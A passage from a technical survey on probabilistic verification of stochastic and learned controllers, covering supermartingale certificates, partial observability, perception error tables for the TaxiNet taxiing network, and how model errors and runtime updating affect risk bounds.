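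Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, removed this restriction. As in model checking, they combine the system with an automaton that follows the run. The run meets the requirement if it visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. Their certificate has two functions:

- The safety function starts at or below a negative number η and is at least 0 wherever the automaton can no longer accept. It falls by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes in one step lie in a range of width M. The chance that it ever reaches 0 is then at most exp(8ηε/M²).
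- The liveness function is never negative and falls by a fixed amount on average outside the accepting states, so the run must keep returning to them. At an accepting state it may rise again by a limited amount.

In one example, a point on a line starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If it ever passes 100, it stays there forever. The point must be at or below 0 infinitely often. The safety function −9 + 5x/16 has η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the chance of failure is at most exp(−10), or about 0.000045.

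Their algorithm finds such functions by writing polynomials with unknown coefficients, turning the conditions into algebraic constraints on the coefficients, and giving these to an SMT solver. It proved six requirements on this walk with probability 0.9999, in 0.35 to 172 seconds each. All tests had one variable and used linear functions. The method also needs a polynomial controller, which rules out ordinary neural policies.

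*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) also extends certificates for probability 1 to lower probabilities, and computes upper and lower bounds. Its policies and certificates are polynomials too.

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many training methods estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the right reward, subtracting this function from its maximum gives a certificate for an omega-regular property that holds with probability 1.

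In a simple example, a drone cannot crash and lands with probability 0.3 at each step. It earns a reward of 1 per step once it is down, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent. Being down is worth 10 and flying is worth about 7.3. The certificate is 10 minus the value of the current state, so it is 0 on the ground and 2.7 in the air. After one step in the air, the certificate's expected value falls to 0.7 × 2.7, or about 1.9.

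Abate and colleagues confirmed the result on small grid worlds where they could compute the value function exactly. A value function learned by a network is only approximate, so a verifier would still have to check it. The theorem covers only guarantees that hold with probability 1, so it does not apply to the original drone, which can crash.

### Noise and an adversary together

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) considers both noise and quantities with no known probabilities. Some of these quantities are parameters, such as a steady wind, and others are actions, such as a wind that can turn. The paper's "demonic" requirement must hold for every parameter value and every rule for choosing actions.

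They handle the parameters by adding them to the state, where they never change. An ordinary certificate for this larger system can then take different values for different parameters. The earlier two-phase landing shows what this gains. Suppose V is 1 after a crash, so that its value in every other state is a bound on the risk from there:

| | V before touchdown | V before approach |
|---|---|---|
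| Steady tailwind | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 |
| Steady headwind | 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595 |
| Wind that can turn | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 |

If the state includes the wind's direction, the certificate proves the exact risk in a steady wind. Otherwise, V must have a single value before touchdown that covers both winds, which overestimates the risk as much as assuming rectangularity does. Including unknown parameters in the state adds a variable for each one.

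Mallik and Žikelić's algorithms again require polynomials, and their experiments are on random walks. The learner-verifier loop handles neural policies, but Žikelić et al. and Badings et al. tested it only with disturbances whose probabilities are known.

In principle, the loop could include the drone's wind. The verifier would check each grid point once for calm and once for gusts, and the training penalty would use whichever gave the higher expected value. If the wind could take any strength within limits, the interval arithmetic would include it as one more range. This would add little work per point, but the same V would have to decrease in expectation under every wind, which makes a suitable function harder to find.

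## Partial observation and errors in the model

A correctly computed bound can still be misleading about a real drone if the model has errors, which more computing does not fix. The adversary in the model may have information that no real opponent has, or the controller may observe more than its sensors would detect. The model's probabilities may also be wrong.

### What the adversary can see

Standard model checkers let the adversary see the whole state, including the results of hidden coin tosses. The resulting worst-case bound is safe, because this adversary can do anything a less informed one can, but it can be too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose the drone evades a jammer by picking one of 1,000 radio channels at random for each message. A real jammer that can't see the choice blocks a given message with probability 1/1,000. In the model, a jammer that moves after the draw can read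 the channel from the state and block every message.

The modeller can sometimes put the jammer's move before the draw, as in the coin-guessing game. But if the drone draws a pattern of channels at take-off and follows it for the whole flight, the pattern stays in the state, and the jammer can read it at every later step.

In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio limit what the adversary knows. They give each component of the system its own local adversary, which sees only the variables that component can read. Together, the local adversaries form a distributed scheduler. This model describes the jammer correctly, but Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute or even approximate the maximum probability of reaching a given state under distributed schedulers.

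The proof needs only one component that cannot see the state. This component feeds letters to a machine that changes state at random, with odds that depend on the letter. Because the component gets no feedback, each of its deterministic plans is a fixed sequence of letters. For example, a wind might blow calm, gusty, gusty wherever the drone is. Giro and D'Argenio show that randomising would not help the component. Suppose that either some sequence makes the machine accept with probability above 0.99, or no sequence does so with probability above 0.01. Madani, Hanks and Condon had already proved, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), that no algorithm can always tell which is the case. An estimate of the highest achievable acceptance probability to within 0.4 would settle the question, so no algorithm can always provide one.

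An adversary that observes the full state needs only one choice per state, but one that observes nothing must choose based on the probability of being in each state. A run without a time limit can produce infinitely many of these probability distributions.

With a time limit, the problem becomes solvable, if slow. After 39 steps, the drone is still flying with probability below one in a million, whatever the wind does. Trying all 2³⁹ wind sequences, about 550 billion, would therefore give a blind wind's worst case to within one in a million. (The answer is 0.10 again, because constant gusts require no information.)

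*An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) gives an algorithm for approximating the smallest probability of reaching a state. With it, one can approximate the guaranteed probability of landing against a single blind opponent, even without a time limit. For distributed schedulers in general, a later paper by Giro and D'Argenio, *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, gives a refinement technique that uses standard model checking to tighten the bounds.

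### What the controller can see

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds an observation function to an MDP. In state s the controller receives only o(s), which may be the same in many states. Its best action can then depend on everything it has observed so far.

The theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon applies here too, because a controller that always receives the same observation is like the blind component. No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given limit when there is no deadline. Checking a given policy with finite memory is much easier than searching for a policy.

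Let m be the contents of the policy's memory. The policy acts by π(o(s), m) and then updates its memory to μ(o(s), m). We can treat each pair (s, m) as one state of a larger model:

P((s, m), w, (s′, m′)) = P(s, π(o(s), m), w, s′) if m′ = μ(o(s), m), and 0 otherwise.

If the wind observes everything, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and value iteration works as before. Limiting what a fixed policy observes therefore does not make it harder to verify. Verification is harder when the wind has only partial information, because the problem then becomes a POMDP.

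Suppose the drone descends until it feels a gust, then diverts to the empty field, where its crash risk is 0.01. This takes one bit of memory. Before the first gust, the worst-case risk satisfies

x = max(0.02 + 0.4x, 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.01),

so x = 0.037, compared with 0.10 for the policy that always descends.

The observation function can be the hardest part of a POMDP to obtain. The bridge study in *COOL-MC* assumes that inspection ratings show each bridge's true condition, although trained inspectors can differ by several points on the ten-point scale. Gross made this assumption because a POMDP would need estimates of inspection accuracy, which are rarely available for real bridges.

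### Recurrent networks and long histories

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. On a computer this memory is finite, but 64 numbers of 32 bits each have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations of values. A tool that runs the network on every reachable pair (s, m) would explore only some of them. But if each history leaves a slightly different hidden state, there are as many pairs as histories. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and a trillion after 40.

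One could round the network's hidden state to one of a few hundred values and verify the rounded network. The proof would apply only to that network, so the drone would have to fly with it.

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. The models used as policies earlier saw only the current state, but an agent that rereads its whole conversation has a memory as large as its context window. Even a short window of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents. Because this number is finite, verification is decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible contents to list. If the agent can also write notes to a file of unlimited size, its memory is no longer finite, and no general algorithm can verify it.

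If an agent acts on its full conversation history, a designer can make it checkable by replacing that history with a short summary in a fixed format. A summary with 50 possible values multiplies the number of states in the model by at most 50. Simulation works even with the full history, but it gives no upper bound over all adversaries.

### Replacing the camera with a table

Many controllers rely on camera images. An exact model of such a controller would need a probability for every image the camera might produce. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a study of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to steer aircraft along taxiways. The 24-layer network takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, which a simple controller then uses to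 steer.

They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, measured on 11,108 images. Here is the part for heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Let α(y | s) be the probability that the network gives the estimate y when the true state is s. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

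P(s, s′) = Σ α(y | s), summing over the estimates y for which the controller steers from s to s′.

The result is a Markov chain with five positions and three headings, however many weights the network has. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

The table is an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The network never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

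### When errors come in clusters

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The Markov chain adds the assumption that the network's errors are independent from step to step, given the true state. But causes of error such as glare or a wet surface often last for many frames.

Assuming that a network's errors are independent is not always cautious, because clustering can raise or lower the risk. Suppose a network misreads one frame in ten, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. Over three frames the risk is 0.001 if errors are independent, but 0.1 if glare spoils either all three frames or none. If instead a single misreading in 20 frames were enough to cause a failure, the probability of failure would be 0.88 with independent errors, but 0.1 if glare spoiled either all 20 frames or none.

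The assumption also affects safeguards. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects suspicious images and takes another reading, up to a set limit. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70 to 76 per cent. The model treats rejections as independent, so three in a row have probability 0.179³, or about 0.006. But if low sun caused the first rejection, the next image will probably be rejected too.

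In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) account separately for lighting, one shared cause of errors, by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and making a table for each. Accuracy on heading was 91.25 per cent in bright light and 53.87 per cent in the dark. They then computed the risk over two stretches of 20 steps for an aircraft with a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the centre line and pointing straight along it.

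| First stretch | Second stretch | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Lighting redrawn at every step | Lighting redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result from a single pooled table. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, just as choosing the wind by coin toss at every step understated the risk of a gusty day. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers literally because their aircraft model is very simple.

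They can also leave the lighting unspecified. They look for a condition on the starting distribution that keeps the risk in each stretch to at most ε, whatever the lighting. The distribution of aircraft that have not failed must satisfy the same condition after each stretch. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, in whatever order light and dark occur. For TaxiNet they found such a condition with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.97 after ten stretches. This bound is valid but too high for an aircraft to be approved. They still assume that errors within each stretch are independent from step to step.

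One can instead bound the size of the errors and let them vary freely within the bound. Conformal prediction computes such a bound from measured errors, so that a new error stays below it with, for example, 95 per cent probability. Over many steps the allowed errors accumulate and the result becomes very conservative. Geng and Waite reduce this effect in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) by computing different bounds for different states, because a camera may be accurate in one position and poor in another. In two case studies, this gave less conservative results than earlier methods.

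### How small errors add up

All of these tables and the wind probabilities contain some error. The usual measure of this error is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most e in every state, for every action and wind. How far off can the failure probability be?

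Imagine the real drone and the model running side by side from the same state. We can draw their next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. As long as they have agreed so far, they have the same history, so the policy and the adversary make the same choices in both. They therefore agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. One can fail without the other only if they have parted, so

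|true failure probability − computed failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

This bound on the error holds for every adversary, including the worst one. For e = 0.001 and H = 200, the bound is about 0.18. The error can be this large. If the model assigns crashes probability 0 and the real drone crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, the computed risk over 200 steps is 0 and the true risk is about 0.18.

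In the bridge study, the computed risk over 20 years is 3.5 per cent. If each year's distribution were off by 0.01, the true risk could be as high as 22 per cent.

To keep the error in a 200-step risk below one in a million, e must be at most about 5 in a billion. If the only possible error were an event missing from the model, showing with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below 5 in a billion per step would take about 600 million steps without seeing it. Data will therefore rarely support a risk estimate to six decimals, even when the model checker has computed them correctly.

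When runs end by themselves, a better bound is e times the largest average number of steps. Suppose the drone's true crash probability in gusts is 0.035 per step instead of 0.03, and its landing probability is lower by the same amount. Then e is 0.005, a flight in gusts takes 3.33 steps on average, and the bound is 0.0167. The true risk is 0.035/0.30, or 0.1167, which exceeds the model's risk of 0.10 by exactly the bound.

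Treating every disagreement between the model and the real system as a crash is usually too pessimistic. Interval models do better because they compute the consequences of the worst disagreement. Both methods assume that the error stays within the stated limits, which may stop being true when the drone moves somewhere new.

### Checking whether the model still fits

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give a test for this. They first build an interval MDP from data on how well the system perceives its state, and compute a bound on the probability of success. Then they collect data in the new environment and score how well the old intervals fit:

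1. For each state, count how often each estimate occurs in the new data, and add 1 to every count.
2. Draw many candidate distributions at random, with those that fit the counts best the likeliest to come up. (Statisticians call this sampling from a Dirichlet posterior.)
3. Find the share of candidates that lie inside the old intervals.
4. Take the median of these shares over all states.

In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle drives to a point whose position it can only estimate. The interval model guaranteed success with probability at least 0.58. In four data sets from the original environment, every run succeeded and the scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates were biased, the vehicle succeeded between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and every score was 0.

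The test separates these cases perfectly, but they are easy ones. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still covered them. Conditions can also change in nearly half the states without affecting the median much, and those may be the dangerous states. Their formal guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the test, which takes the lowest score. They preferred the median because states with little data get very low scores even when nothing has changed.

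They also tested a trained network that drives a car up a hill, using a second network to read the car's position from an image. The guarantee was 0.9991, but the two starting states they report are already close to the goal, and in one the car is at top speed. Building the model took about five minutes for a system with two variables, and they name scalability as the method's main limitation.

### Verification during operation

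This test happens before deployment. A more ambitious plan is to keep measuring while the system runs, update the probabilities, verify the policy again, and switch to a safer mode if the policy no longer meets its requirement. Repeating the verification can be fast, since PRISM takes a fraction of a second on the taxiing model and a single drone's model is even smaller.

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a tool for the middle steps. It takes several linked models, estimates their parameters from expert knowledge, logs and run-time data, and works out the order in which to solve them. In the paper's example, a robot helps a person put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, and another gives the probability that a camera system correctly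 recognises whether the person is comfortable. Both probabilities go into a POMDP, which is used because the robot never knows for certain how the person feels. The tool then looks for the best policy for dressing the person quickly or slowly.

When one number changes, the tool can recompute everything that depends on it. In the example, though, the data on picking up the coat come from preliminary tests of the arm, and the tool computes the policy itself rather than using a trained network. Volk and colleagues show in 2026 that Storm accepts both interval MDPs and POMDPs. Much of the software for such a loop therefore exists, but these works do not demonstrate the whole loop running around a trained policy in flight.

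Updating also takes time. Estimating a perception error rate to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 738 independent readings by Hoeffding's inequality. At one reading per second, that is about 12 minutes, far longer than a landing. Counting the errors also requires knowing the true position, which is easy in a test and hard in flight.

Old data can slow the response further. Suppose engineers recorded 30 crashes in 1,000 gusty steps, and conditions then change so that the next 100 steps contain 6. The estimated crash rate is 0.033 per step from the pooled data and 0.06 from the new data alone. If the chance of flying on is still 0.70, the corresponding eventual risks are 0.11 and 0.20. Giving old data less weight makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier.

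Learning a crash rate by observing crashes is undesirable, so a monitor has to measure things that vary often and harmlessly, such as wind speed or disagreement between two sensors, and rely on the model to connect them to crashes. If the model omits a cause of crashes, such as ice on the propellers, updating its existing probabilities will not add it.
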